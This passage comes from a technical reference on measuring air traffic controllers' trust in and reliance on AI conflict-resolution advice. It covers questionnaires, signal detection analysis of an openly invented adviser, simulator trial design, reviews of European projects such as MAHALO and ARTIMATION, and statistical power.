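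Twelve items are too many to answer every half hour, so the 2025 paper also introduces a three-item version, the S-TIAS. People rate whether they are confident in the AI, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. Scores were higher for AI assistants described as competent or fair than for those described as poor or biased. Alpha was 0.97, which is high enough to suggest that the three items are nearly the same question, and none of them measures distrust. Scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the AI's recommendations, but participants only read descriptions of the AI, so the studies couldn't test whether they would have followed them.

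A more recent scale isn't always better. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives another questionnaire 62% on a quality checklist, partly because the questionnaire's final items don't capture trust as its developers define it.

### What controllers do with the advice

Researchers can calculate most measures of reliance from the simulator's log:

- acceptance rate: the share of all advisories that the controller accepts
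- over-reliance: the share of wrong advisories that she accepts
- under-reliance: the share of right advisories that she rejects
- checking: the share of advisories that she visibly verifies before deciding, for example by measuring a distance on the radar display or asking a pilot what climb rate is possible
- response time: the time from the advisory's appearance to her decision

Whether a controller is over-relying or under-relying on the tool depends on which advisories count as correct, so researchers need to define this before the trial. For example, suppose a controller rejects one of the 30 lucky climbs and descents from the robustness check. The controller is under-relying on the tool if a correct advisory only has to maintain separation, but has caught an error if it must also be fail-safe.

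They also need a rule for advisories that the controller changes. Counting them all as rejected was adequate for the earlier table, but it loses information. If the adviser wrongly recommends that aircraft A climb to 360 and the controller clears it to 340 instead, she has avoided the error. If it recommends turning an aircraft the wrong way and she makes the turn slightly larger, she has relied on it. The simplest solution is to log and judge the clearance she gives. Advisories that expire without a response need their own category, because she may never have seen them.

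Acceptance can overstate reliance, since a controller who accepts a heading may have been about to give it anyway. Researchers can check this by asking for her solution before showing the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets of this general kind, from fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and 20% of the time if it was wrong and their own answer was correct. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. None of the datasets involved air traffic. Asking for a solution first also adds to the controller's work and may make her defend her own plan, so a reasonable compromise is to pause the simulation and ask in only a sample of conflicts.

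Low use can have causes other than low trust. In the second SATI simulation, some controllers ignored the conflict-detection tool because they doubted its reliability, while others didn't find it useful. Usage logs would look the same for both groups, so designers couldn't tell from them whether to make the tool more accurate or build a different one.

Response times are also ambiguous. A two-second acceptance may mean that the conflict was easy or that the controller didn't think about it, and a slow one may mean that she was checking or busy elsewhere. If she accepts half of the advisories in 2 seconds and half in 30, the mean of 16 seconds hides the quick acceptances and suggests that she read every advisory carefully. Evaluators can learn more by counting the acceptances that came too quickly for anyone to have read the advisory, and by checking whether she takes longer over the error-prone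 climbs and descents.

Changes in reliance may also appear outside the tool. *Trust Observations in Validation Exercises* (Amato, Felici and colleagues, 2011) compared current practice with two configurations of a new advisory tool. Controllers spent considerably more time talking to neighbouring sectors when they used the less flexible and less trusted configuration, although their radio calls to aircraft hardly changed. The researchers concluded that controllers were making up for the tool's limitations. The extra conversation may have come from the stricter working method as much as from distrust, but a log of accepted and rejected advisories would not have shown it in either case.

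### Eye movements and bodily signals

Eye-tracking records where a controller looks, for how long and in what order, so it can reveal checks that the log doesn't record, such as a glance at aircraft B before she accepts a climb for A. Kelly and colleagues cite experiments by Muir and Moray (1996) in simulated process control, in which people looked less often at automation that was more reliable and that they trusted more. Looking less often may therefore be a sign of trust, but not necessarily of too much trust. Moray and a colleague showed that it is rational never to look at a perfectly reliable system.

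To interpret eye movements, researchers have to decide in advance what the controller needed to see. For A's climb, that would include B's position and A's actual rate of climb. If she accepts the advice without looking at either, she can't have checked it properly. But she may look at both and still misjudge them, so eye-tracking is better evidence of a missing check than of an adequate one.

Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size respond to mental effort and arousal, and pupils also respond to light, so none of these signals is specific to trust. A controller's heart rate may rise because she doubts an advisory, because two aircraft are close together or because the sector is full. The signals are more useful as evidence of workload, for example to test whether explanations make the job harder.

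Brain imaging comes closer to measuring the attitude itself. Scharowski and colleagues cite studies that link trust to brain areas involved in reward, prediction and uncertainty, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. These findings support measuring trust and distrust separately, but they don't give control rooms a way to measure operators' trust.

### A worked trial of the example adviser

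Suppose 20 controllers try the invented adviser with and without explanations. In each condition, every controller sees 36 right advisories and 4 wrong ones, for a total of 720 right and 80 wrong. The controllers complete a trust questionnaire after each condition, and the mean score is 5.0 out of 7 both times.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
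| Right advisories accepted | 684 of 720 (95%) | 648 of 720 (90%) |
| Wrong advisories accepted (over-reliance) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Right advisories rejected (under-reliance) | 36 of 720 (5%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| All advisories accepted (acceptance rate) | 732 of 800 (91.5%) | 664 of 800 (83.0%) |
| Correct decisions | 716 of 800 (89.5%) | 712 of 800 (89.0%) |

With explanations, controllers accepted a third as many wrong advisories, but the trust score does not reflect this. The explanations may have raised controllers' trust in advice for level flight from 5 to 6 and lowered it for climbs and descents from 5 to 4. If controllers gave both equal weight when rating the adviser as a whole, the average would stay at 5 even though their trust had become better calibrated.

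The acceptance rate points the wrong way, as it did in the earlier campaign to raise trust. Nine in ten advisories in the trial are right, so they dominate the figure:

acceptance rate = 0.9 × share of right advisories accepted + 0.1 × share of wrong advisories accepted.

The acceptance rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% without explanations and 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83.0% with them. Controllers who accepted 85% of the right advisories and 65% of the wrong ones would also have an acceptance rate of 83.0%, although they would be worse on both counts than controllers without explanations. Even the number of correct decisions is slightly higher without explanations, because it gives a needless rejection the same weight as an accepted error.

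The explanations led to 32 fewer accepted errors but 36 more needless rejections. However, the trial contained twice the adviser's usual share of wrong advisories. At the usual 5%, and if controllers behaved the same way, explanations would prevent 20 accepted errors and cause about 48 more needless rejections per 1,000 advisories. They would be worthwhile if an accepted error did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which it almost certainly does. Separate evidence is needed to show whether controllers would behave the same way when errors are rarer.

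### Telling better judgement from greater caution

Controllers with explanations rejected more advisories, both right and wrong, so they might just have become more cautious. Signal detection theory can separate caution from the ability to tell right advisories from wrong ones. It assumes that each advisory gives the controller an impression of how sound it is. Right advisories seem sounder on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong advisories seem sounder than some right ones. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right advisories and one for wrong ones. The controller accepts any advisory that seems sounder than some threshold.

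Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people working with automated aids, measures it in standard deviations and assumes that both curves have the same spread. If d′ is zero, the controller can't tell right advice from wrong at all. The formula is

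d′ = z(share of right advisories accepted) − z(share of wrong advisories accepted),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. For the trial:

- without explanations, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.645 − 0.253 ≈ 1.39
- with explanations, d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.282 + 0.842 ≈ 2.12

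So the controllers became better at telling right advisories from wrong ones. If they had just raised their threshold for accepting advice, d′ would have stayed at 1.39, and accepting 90% of the right advisories would have meant accepting about 46% of the wrong ones, not the 20% they accepted in the trial. To accept only 20% of the wrong ones through caution alone, they would have had to reject about 29% of the right ones.

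The threshold also moved. A common measure of it is minus the average of the two z values, which is −0.95 without explanations and −0.22 with them. Negative values mean a general tendency to accept, so with explanations the controllers were still inclined to accept advice, but less strongly. Berger and colleagues also separate people's ability to discriminate from their general willingness to rely on advice, and they found both inadequate in their ten datasets.

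A high d′ doesn't guarantee safety. If controllers with a d′ of 2.12 relaxed their standards enough to accept 99% of correct advisories, they would also accept about 58% of wrong ones. Trial reports should therefore always give over-reliance alongside d′.

The calculation is also unreliable for individual controllers. A controller who accepts none of her 4 wrong advisories has a share of 0%, for which z is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses this correction. With it, a controller who accepts all 36 right advisories and no wrong ones gets a d′ of about 3.49. Accepting a single wrong one lowers her d′ to 2.74, a drop larger than the difference between the two conditions.

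Pooling all 20 controllers, as in the worked figures, makes the result steadier but hides differences between people. The 48 errors accepted without explanations could mean that 12 controllers accepted all 4 of theirs and the other 8 accepted none, or that every controller accepted 2 or 3. In the first case, the service provider should find out what those 8 controllers do differently and teach it to the others. In the second, the display is a more likely cause.

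### Choosing measures

The choice depends on what the researchers need to find out, and most trials need several measures.

| Question | Main measure | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do controllers catch the tool's errors? | Over-reliance, separately for each type of conflict | Under-reliance and d′ |
| Do they rely on the advice or just agree with it? | Their own solution before they see the advice, in a sample of conflicts | Which of the two was right |
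| How do they check it? | Eye-tracking and logged checks | Response times and workload |
| Why do they accept or reject it? | Interviews, with separate trust and distrust scores | Ratings for each function of the tool |
| Is their trust changing? | A short questionnaire after every session | How often the tool was wrong in that session |

A developer who can cover only one row should choose the first, because it bears most directly on whether a wrong advisory reaches an aircraft. For that row, the trial must include wrong advisories, because a trial in which the adviser is always right can measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. Some developers may hesitate to plant errors in a demonstration of their own product.

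The most common mistake is probably to give controllers one questionnaire after a single session. Kelly and colleagues warn that results from a few days in a simulator may not represent longer use. Amato and colleagues had controllers rate the tool on a six-item version of SATI after each exercise. Scores rose over time for the more flexible configuration and fell for the stricter one, which a single early questionnaire would have missed. According to interviews, the rise came partly from controllers adapting their own methods to the tool, so a rising score doesn't show that the tool's advice is good.

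Small changes can also invalidate a questionnaire. Researchers often replace "the system" with the name of their tool or drop items that don't seem to fit, then cite the original scale's reliability, which may no longer apply. Scharowski and colleagues recommend rechecking a scale after any change. Translation is a bigger change than either of these, and Kelly and colleagues point out that some European languages use the same word for trust and confidence, which their controllers insisted on separating.

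Controllers also need to know who will see their answers. One told the SATI team that after an accident a judge would ask why controllers had relied on a tool they didn't trust. A controller who expects her employer to keep her questionnaire may answer with that judge in mind, so researchers should collect the forms themselves and store them under code numbers instead of names.

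## Running simulator trials with controllers

A simulator trial lets researchers watch controllers act on a tool's advice, including its bad advice, without endangering anyone. Most European trials of AI tools so far have tested whether controllers like and accept the advice. Testing whether they notice when the advice is wrong requires a more demanding experiment.

### Designing a trial that can reveal misplaced trust

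Participants should be qualified controllers, including some who have never seen the tool. Students are easier to recruit, but *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) found that they trusted the same conflict advice significantly more than experienced controllers did. Everyone needs enough practice to use the tool without thinking about the buttons. If the service provider plans to warn its controllers about the example adviser's climbs and descents (the adviser and its numbers are invented), participants should hear the same warning, because the trial tests the tool and its training together.

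Controllers should also work similar traffic without the tool, for comparison. In the earlier worked trial, controllers with explanations accepted 20% of the wrong advisories. If 5% of advisories are wrong, they act on a wrong one in 1% of conflicts. The tool therefore reduces errors if unaided controllers give a faulty clearance in 2% of conflicts, but increases them if they do so in 0.5%. Controllers remember conflicts, so researchers need to disguise repeated ones, for example by rotating the traffic and changing the callsigns.

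Practice and tiredness also affect the results, so the order of conditions has to vary between controllers. There are six possible orders for three conditions: an unaided baseline, the adviser without explanations, and the adviser with explanations. The 20 controllers in the worked trial can't be divided equally among six orders, so the researchers should recruit 18 or 24.

Deliberately wrong advice is the hardest part of the trial to get right. At 20 advisories an hour, a two-hour session contains 40, and only 2 of them would be wrong at the adviser's usual error rate. The worked trial doubled this to 4. More errors give more data, but they also make controllers warier than they would be in service, so the trial may understate over-reliance. A controller who has just caught an error will probably check the next few advisories more closely, so the first error should come after a long run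 of good advice, and the researchers should report the responses to it separately.

The errors should be ones that software testing has found, such as an advisory that assumes a heavily loaded aircraft can climb at 1,500 feet a minute. A heading that points one aircraft straight at another is too easy to catch and would make the tool look safer than it is. Controllers who aren't taking part should confirm that each advisory is wrong and that an alert colleague could notice the error. Researchers should tell participants at the start that the tool can make mistakes, and show them afterwards which ones they accepted. Otherwise some will return to work trusting such tools too much.

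Participants also need a full job to do, with radio calls, neighbouring sectors and other traffic. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, people who only had to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, so a trial that gives participants little other work can make a dangerous tool look safe.

Finally, the researchers have to fix the pass criteria before they see any results. Suppose the limit for over-reliance is 20%. In the worked trial, controllers accepted 16 of the 80 errors, which is exactly 20%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. To be 95% confident that it is below 20%, the researchers could allow at most 9 accepted errors out of 80, or 11%. They would have to allow fewer if a few controllers accounted for most of the accepted errors, because the 80 decisions would then provide less independent evidence.

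### MAHALO and advice in the controller's own style

MAHALO, an EU-funded project that finished in 2022, studied whether a tool should solve conflicts the way the controller would, explain itself, or both. The idea of matching the controller's style came from an earlier project, MUFASA, in which 16 controllers received disguised replays of their own past solutions, presented as a computer's advice. They accepted these more readily than other advice, but according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* they still rejected 61 of 256, or 23.8%. That figure matters when measuring under-reliance, since controllers may reject sound advice just because they solve the same conflict differently on different days.

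*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* reports MAHALO's main trial, for which Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and obtained usable data from 32. The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by themselves. Four to six weeks later, they returned to respond to advice from three models. A personal model imitated the controller's own solutions, and a group model imitated the whole group's. An optimised model was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from the flight path as possible, regardless of the controllers' preferences.

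The advice also came in three displays. The simplest showed the new heading as a line. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest added a text explanation that included the tool's target separation. Three models, three displays and two traffic scenarios made 18 runs per controller.

The choice of model affected controllers' responses, but not consistently. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed significantly more with the personal and group advisories than with the optimised ones. In one Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimised advisories, altering the separation by only 0.54 nautical miles on average, compared with 1.62 for advisories modelled on their own solutions. This may be because the optimised model behaved very differently in the two countries. In Italy it gave advice early and aimed for a separation of 6.6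 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the scenario, while in Sweden it gave advice late and aimed for more than 10. The Swedish controllers may have disliked late advice with an unusually wide margin, regardless of whose style it followed.

The team also couldn't train reliable personal models, because each controller had solved each scenario only six times, often inconsistently. Instead, it based the personal advice on whatever patterns it found. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but only some of their results fit this conclusion.

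The displays made no significant difference overall, but their effect seemed to depend on how much separation controllers liked to leave. Those whose habits were close to the optimised model's target tended to respond equally well or better when the display showed more. The others tended to respond less well and change the advice more. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the median change in separation was zero for the first group and 2.57 nautical miles for the second. Controllers seem to have read the target and used it to judge the advice, which is what an explanation should let them do.

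However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven measures, three displays and four scenarios (two in each country) allow 84 comparisons between the groups, and about 4 would be significant by chance. The paper lists 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction.

MAHALO's design also limits what can be learned about reliance. Controllers in Italy could not reject an advisory outright; they could only carry it out or change the instruction to the same aircraft. No controller had to use the radio, and each faced the same two conflicts nine times. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research results service, includes trust in the project's research question, but none of the seven measures in the main paper is a trust rating.

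Personalised advice might even increase over-reliance. Suppose a controller often clears aircraft to climb through occupied levels when the aircraft look quick enough. If the invented adviser imitated her, it would recommend the climb for the heavily loaded aircraft A, and she would take this as confirmation of her own plan. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recognises part of this problem. It warns that imitating an individual may make the whole system perform worse, and recommends testing personalised tools against performance targets.

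### ARTIMATION and three forms of explanation

ARTIMATION ran at about the same time and tested three ways of presenting a solution from a genetic algorithm. The algorithm generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and combines and varies them to find better ones. The "black box" display showed only the chosen solution and the instructions to give. The heat map added the other paths the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with what the controller would have to do if she delayed.

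The participants were 11 experts (mostly instructors) and 10 students near the end of their training. They watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. The table shows which display they preferred and their average ratings, out of 5, for how well they understood the advice.

| Display | Understanding, experts | Understanding, students | Preferred by experts | Preferred by students |
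|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Heat map | 3.5 | 4.1 | None | 3 of 10 |
| Storyboard | 3.2 | 3.7 | None | 1 of 10 |

Across both groups, participants rated the black box as significantly easier to understand than the storyboard and more acceptable than either alternative. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between displays. In brain recordings, the experts' immediate reaction appeared to favour the storyboard over the black box, but that difference wasn't significant either.

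People rated their understanding of the advice highest with the black box display, which gave no explanation. The rating combined two questions, whether the solution was easy to understand and whether the participant understood why the algorithm had produced it. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reports separate averages for nine experts. On the first question, the black box scored clearly higher, with 4.56 in easy scenarios against 3.67 for the heat map and 3.56 for the storyboard. On the second, the three displays scored almost equally in easy scenarios and exactly equally, at 3.44, in hard ones. So the explanations made the screen harder to read without giving these experts a better idea of the reasons for the solution.

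That preliminary paper also claims that more explanation increases trust. Average trust was 3.22 for the heat map and 2.89 for the black box, a total difference of three points across nine people. The full trial, which found no significant difference, is better evidence.

The experts preferred the black box mainly because it let them decide faster. "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool," one of them said. But their preferences don't show whether a controller given only a recommendation would have caught a bad one, and the experts worried that colleagues who trusted such a tool would stop checking it. Some of their objections were to the particular explanation designs. The heat map, for example, hid aircraft tracks and used red, which controllers associate with a need for immediate action. A less cluttered explanation might have done better.

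Experts usually compared the advice with their own plan and assumed theirs was better. Students treated the two as equals and more often doubted their own solution when the tool disagreed. A service provider should include newly qualified controllers in its trial and report their results separately, since they may be the most likely to accept a wrong advisory.

### TAPAS, TRUSTY and JARVIS

TAPAS, a Spanish-led project, tested explanations in conflict resolution and in the slower task of balancing traffic against airspace capacity. Controllers from ENAIRE, Spain's service provider, took part in Madrid along with trainers and industry representatives. The team varied the traffic and the degree of automation, up to the point where the human mainly monitored. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* quotes the coordinator as saying that observation and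 feedback showed "impressive user acceptance", but gives no number of participants or ratings. He also says that, as with chess moves, some decisions need no explanation and others need a lot, and that beyond a certain point more detail adds nothing. This fits ARTIMATION's results, but without figures it remains an expert's impression.

TRUSTY concerned remote towers, where controllers watch an airfield through cameras. *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (ENAC, 2025) describes a March 2025 trial with 17 experienced controllers at ENAC, France's civil aviation school. Each controller handled traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac by radio while supervising a small aerodrome, Muret-Lherm, where AI detected events from video and sound. According to CORDIS, the tool also estimates the controller's workload, stress and acceptance from brain activity and skin conductance, and is eventually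 meant to adapt its explanations to the controller's state.

Supervising two airfields divides a controller's attention, so this set-up would suit testing for over-reliance. Researchers could have the tool miss a vehicle on the runway at Muret while Toulouse is busy, and time how long the controller takes to notice. However, ENAC says the experiment was not meant to measure controller performance. Its announcement gives no results, so any figures would be in the validation report that CORDIS lists among the project's publications.

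JARVIS, the conflict-resolution test mentioned at the start of this reference, has the most useful set of conditions. Its controllers (eight, according to Unmanned Airspace) worked with conflict detection alone, with added advice based on expert judgment, and with added advice from a trained model. Comparing the two kinds of advice separates the effect of machine learning from the effect of having any advice. MAHALO and ARTIMATION could not separate these effects because neither had an unaided condition in its main trial. The trained part of the tool, called CORA, ranks solutions generated by another program, which limits the harm a poor model can do, provided those solutions are safe.

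ENAC (2025) reports that the participants had more than ten years' experience and that each session lasted three days. It adds that the simulator automated the pilots and coordination with neighbouring sectors, which removed some of a controller's normal work. ENAC promised results by the end of 2025 but does not appear to have published them.

### LOKI and the 25% claim

The LOKI project at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, developed a "digital controller" called DIRC. It is a Level 2 AI that can take over tasks such as resolving conflicts and handing aircraft to the next sector, rather than only giving advice. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations a human and DIRC together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector.

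DLR's figure of "up to" 25% more capacity with DIRC is the best result, and DLR doesn't give an average, the number of controllers or the number of runs. DLR also doesn't report how the human controller performed when DIRC failed, which is essential for judging whether the extra capacity is safe. Suppose a sector limited to 40 flights an hour could take 50 with DIRC. If DIRC failed while the sector was handling 50, the controller would be responsible for a quarter more traffic than the limit allows, including aircraft she hadn't been controlling. Researchers testing this claim should switch DIRC off without warning at the busiest point.

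DLR also reports that trust depends on performance, clear information about the AI's limits, suitable training and gradual introduction. Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, reports that the team consulted controllers in three workshops and an online survey while developing DIRC. Workshops and surveys are good ways to learn what controllers want from a digital colleague, but they can't establish whether controllers who got all of it would trust DIRC to the right extent.

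### What the trials measured about trust

The table covers the published accounts discussed above. None of them describes a condition with deliberately wrong advice.

| Project | Participants | Evidence about trust | Evidence about reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | 34 controllers, 32 analysed | No trust rating | Advisories accepted or altered and, in Sweden only, rejected |
| ARTIMATION | 11 experts, 10 students | One rating after each display | Whether participants agreed with each solution |
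| TAPAS | Number not given | General feedback | No figures |
| TRUSTY | 17 controllers | The subject of the trial, but no results announced | No figures |
| JARVIS | 8 controllers | Feedback, but no results announced | No figures |
| LOKI | Number not given | Conclusions about what builds trust, without ratings | No figures |

Even ARTIMATION's trust rating is narrow. Participants reported only whether they had felt confident using the tool, and that confidence could have been in the advice, the display or themselves.

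### When explanations helped

In the two trials that published figures, explanations did not generally improve understanding, acceptance or workload. In ARTIMATION, they made understanding and acceptance worse. The display in MAHALO had no significant overall effect on workload. ARTIMATION participants expected explanations to increase their workload if they had to study them during real operations.

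Cocchioni and colleagues draw on both projects to recommend explanations for tasks without time pressure, such as planning, and for occasions when the human and the system would solve a problem differently. These recommendations contradict each other when a controller disagrees with the tool about an urgent conflict between aircraft. In that case, the best compromise seems to be the single checkable figure proposed earlier, such as the climb rate the advice depends on. The most similar explanation tested in either project was MAHALO's text explanation, which gave the target separation and seems to have helped controllers recognise advice that didn't suit them. It is still unknown whether such a figure would also help them recognise unsafe advice.

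Cocchioni and colleagues go too far when they say that an effective system doesn't necessarily need transparency. Controllers may not need it for the 95% of the invented adviser's advisories that are right, but they don't know in advance which ones those are. Acceptance is also a poor test of an explanation because, as the CORDIS summary of MAHALO points out, transparency should lower acceptance when the algorithm is poor.

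The timing of advice raises a similar difficulty. Cocchioni and colleagues want the tool to give advice before the controller has decided what to do, so that she doesn't have to abandon a plan. But according to the CORDIS summary, advice can steer her towards one kind of solution. MAHALO's advisories always moved a single aircraft, for example, whereas some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. Early advice can therefore save her effort, but she has less chance to notice if it is wrong. A trial could compare advice given before and after she decides, using the same planted errors in each case.

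### How often professionals might accept wrong advice

These trials therefore did not measure automation bias. Berger and colleagues analysed datasets from medical diagnosis and other fields that give some idea of its possible size. People in those datasets abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 20% of the time, even though they had committed to an answer first. Controllers who see the advisory first have no answer of their own to defend, so they could well accept wrong advice more often. They could also accept it less often, because they train for years to spot unsafe clearances and, as ARTIMATION's experts showed, tend to prefer their own solutions.

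Modest changes to the existing trials would show whether controllers repeat a tool's mistakes. ARTIMATION already asked participants to draw a solution after seeing the algorithm's. If one solution in each display had contained a hidden fault, the researchers could have counted how many drawings repeated it. A three-day format like that of JARVIS would be even better because it gives controllers time to build trust in the tool. Suppose controllers spend five hours a day in the simulator, with one day for each kind of advice and 20 advisories an hour. Each controller would then receive 100 advisories of each kind. At the adviser's natural error rate, 5 of those would be wrong, which is more than in the worked trial, and the researchers wouldn't have to make the tool less reliable.

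## Checking that findings about trust hold outside the trial

Suppose 20 controllers use a version of the example adviser with a better display, and they accept none of the 80 wrong advisories they receive. (The adviser and all its numbers are invented.) The developer will want to report that controllers catch the tool's errors. A reviewer from the service provider or the authority should first check whether the trial's measures capture trust and reliance, then whether chance could explain the result, whether the participants resemble the workforce, and whether controllers would behave the same way on shift months later. Checking the measures first saves effort, because a large sample of the right people is useless if the questionnaire measures something other than trust.

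### Whether the measure captures trust

A trust questionnaire is valid if it measures trust. The most useful test is whether its scores predict what operators do, but most researchers have studied this only in laboratories. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, tested this on British rail signallers, who work alongside software that sets routes for trains. An observer watched 21 signallers on shift, usually for one 90-minute session each, and noted every five seconds what they were doing. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the software, including whether they trusted it.

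Signallers who intervened the least gave higher ratings for their trust in the software and their understanding of it. But the ratings did not differ between those who monitored it a lot and those who monitored it little. If controllers are similar, a reviewer could take a high trust score as a sign that they will seldom override the adviser, but couldn't tell from it whether they still check its advice.

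The researchers compared high and low groups on 19 statements for three kinds of behaviour, with only 13 or 14 people in each comparison. Nine of these 57 comparisons were significant, but about 3 would be expected to be significant by chance. One signaller also behaved very differently on two days when the same workstation was running smoothly, so a reviewer can misjudge even one person from a single session.

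Trust scores also depend on what people think of automation in general. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report experiments for the US nuclear regulator in a simulated control room. Participants used software that acted either once they approved or unless they objected. Their trust ratings for the two did not differ significantly overall, but the general trust in automation they reported beforehand predicted how they used and rated the software. A reviewer should therefore ask how much the controllers trusted automation in general before they saw the tool. Without those scores, a high average trust rating may only mean that the developer recruited people who like automation.

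### Whether the result could be chance

The statistical power of a trial is its probability of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In the earlier worked trial, all 20 controllers used the adviser both with and without explanations. Statisticians call this a paired design, because they compare each controller's two scores. The smallest average difference that such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

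(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √20 ≈ 0.63 standard deviations,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. An exact calculation, which allows for the small sample, gives about 0.66. The standard deviation here is that of the differences between the controllers' paired scores. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for MAHALO's 32 controllers and 0.7 for TRUSTY's 17.

If the standard deviation is 1.2 points on the seven-point trust scale, the worked trial of 20 controllers can reliably detect a change of about 0.8 points. If explanations changed trust by half a point, the trial would have only a 42% chance of detecting it, so the equal averages of 5.0 are weak evidence that explanations left trust unchanged. Detecting half a point reliably would take about 48 controllers. Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 20 controllers, a difference must be at least 0.56 points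 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate a true difference of half a point.

Rare errors need a different calculation. Even if controllers accept none of the 80 wrong advisories, the true rate of over-reliance could be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3.7%.

This treats the 80 decisions as independent. But each controller made four of them, and a controller who accepts one wrong advisory is probably more likely than her colleagues to accept another. If the correlation between decisions by the same controller is 0.3, the 80 decisions contain only as much information as

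80 ÷ (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 42

independent ones, and the bound rises to about 6.9%. When nobody accepts an error, the trial can't supply the correlation, so the researchers have to take it from an earlier trial or assume a cautious value.

In service, a sector receives 20 advisories an hour, and at the adviser's usual error rate, one of them is wrong. If controllers accept 6.9% of the wrong advisories, they act on one about every 14 hours, and a perfect score in this trial can't rule that out. Giving the same 20 controllers more wrong advisories wouldn't help much. With a correlation of 0.3, their decisions can never provide more information than 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67, independent decisions, and the bound for 67 decisions is still 4.4%. To lower the bound to 1% with four wrong advisories each, the researchers would need about 140 controllers. Few developers could afford that, which is another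 reason to limit the harm of an accepted error by other means, such as the separate climb check.

### Whether the participants resemble the workforce

Some experiments use only students. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, an Australian study using simulated air traffic control, recruited 204 undergraduates with an average age of 21, who took part for course credit or A$40 plus a bonus. A sample of that size can reveal effects too small to detect with 20 controllers. But students lack a controller's training and do not risk losing a licence.

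Watkins and colleagues explain that researchers in the US nuclear regulator's programme first ran three large experiments with novices to work out how to study control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the senior member of the crew so that all participants had a similar experience. The adviser's developer could likewise test many displays with students, then test the best two with controllers.

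Qualified controllers can be unrepresentative too, since those who volunteer may be unusually keen on new technology. Balfe and colleagues reduced this problem by approaching whoever was on duty at the chosen workstations. British controllers also belong to watches, groups that work the same shifts together. Procter and Rouncefield found in *Trustworthy AI* (2025) that watches use the same tools in different ways. If the developer recruits ten controllers from each of two watches, a correlation of only 0.1 between members of a watch means the 20 controllers provide as much information as about 11 independent ones.

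### Whether controllers would still catch errors months later

Researchers have to plant errors often enough to study them, but people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancers and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

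The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, so the setting could explain part of the difference. Other experiments suggest that rarity alone can make people miss more targets. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The search task was artificial, but the setting stayed the same throughout, so a change of setting, the main doubt about the hospital study, cannot explain these results.

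Evans and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a shift in criterion, in which people become less willing to call a doubtful case a target and stop searching sooner. Signal detection theory gives some idea of how large this shift could be for the adviser. A controller who can tell right advice from wrong as well as before, but who takes a lower error rate fully into account, lowers her threshold for accepting advice by

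ln(new odds that an advisory is right ÷ old odds) ÷ d′.

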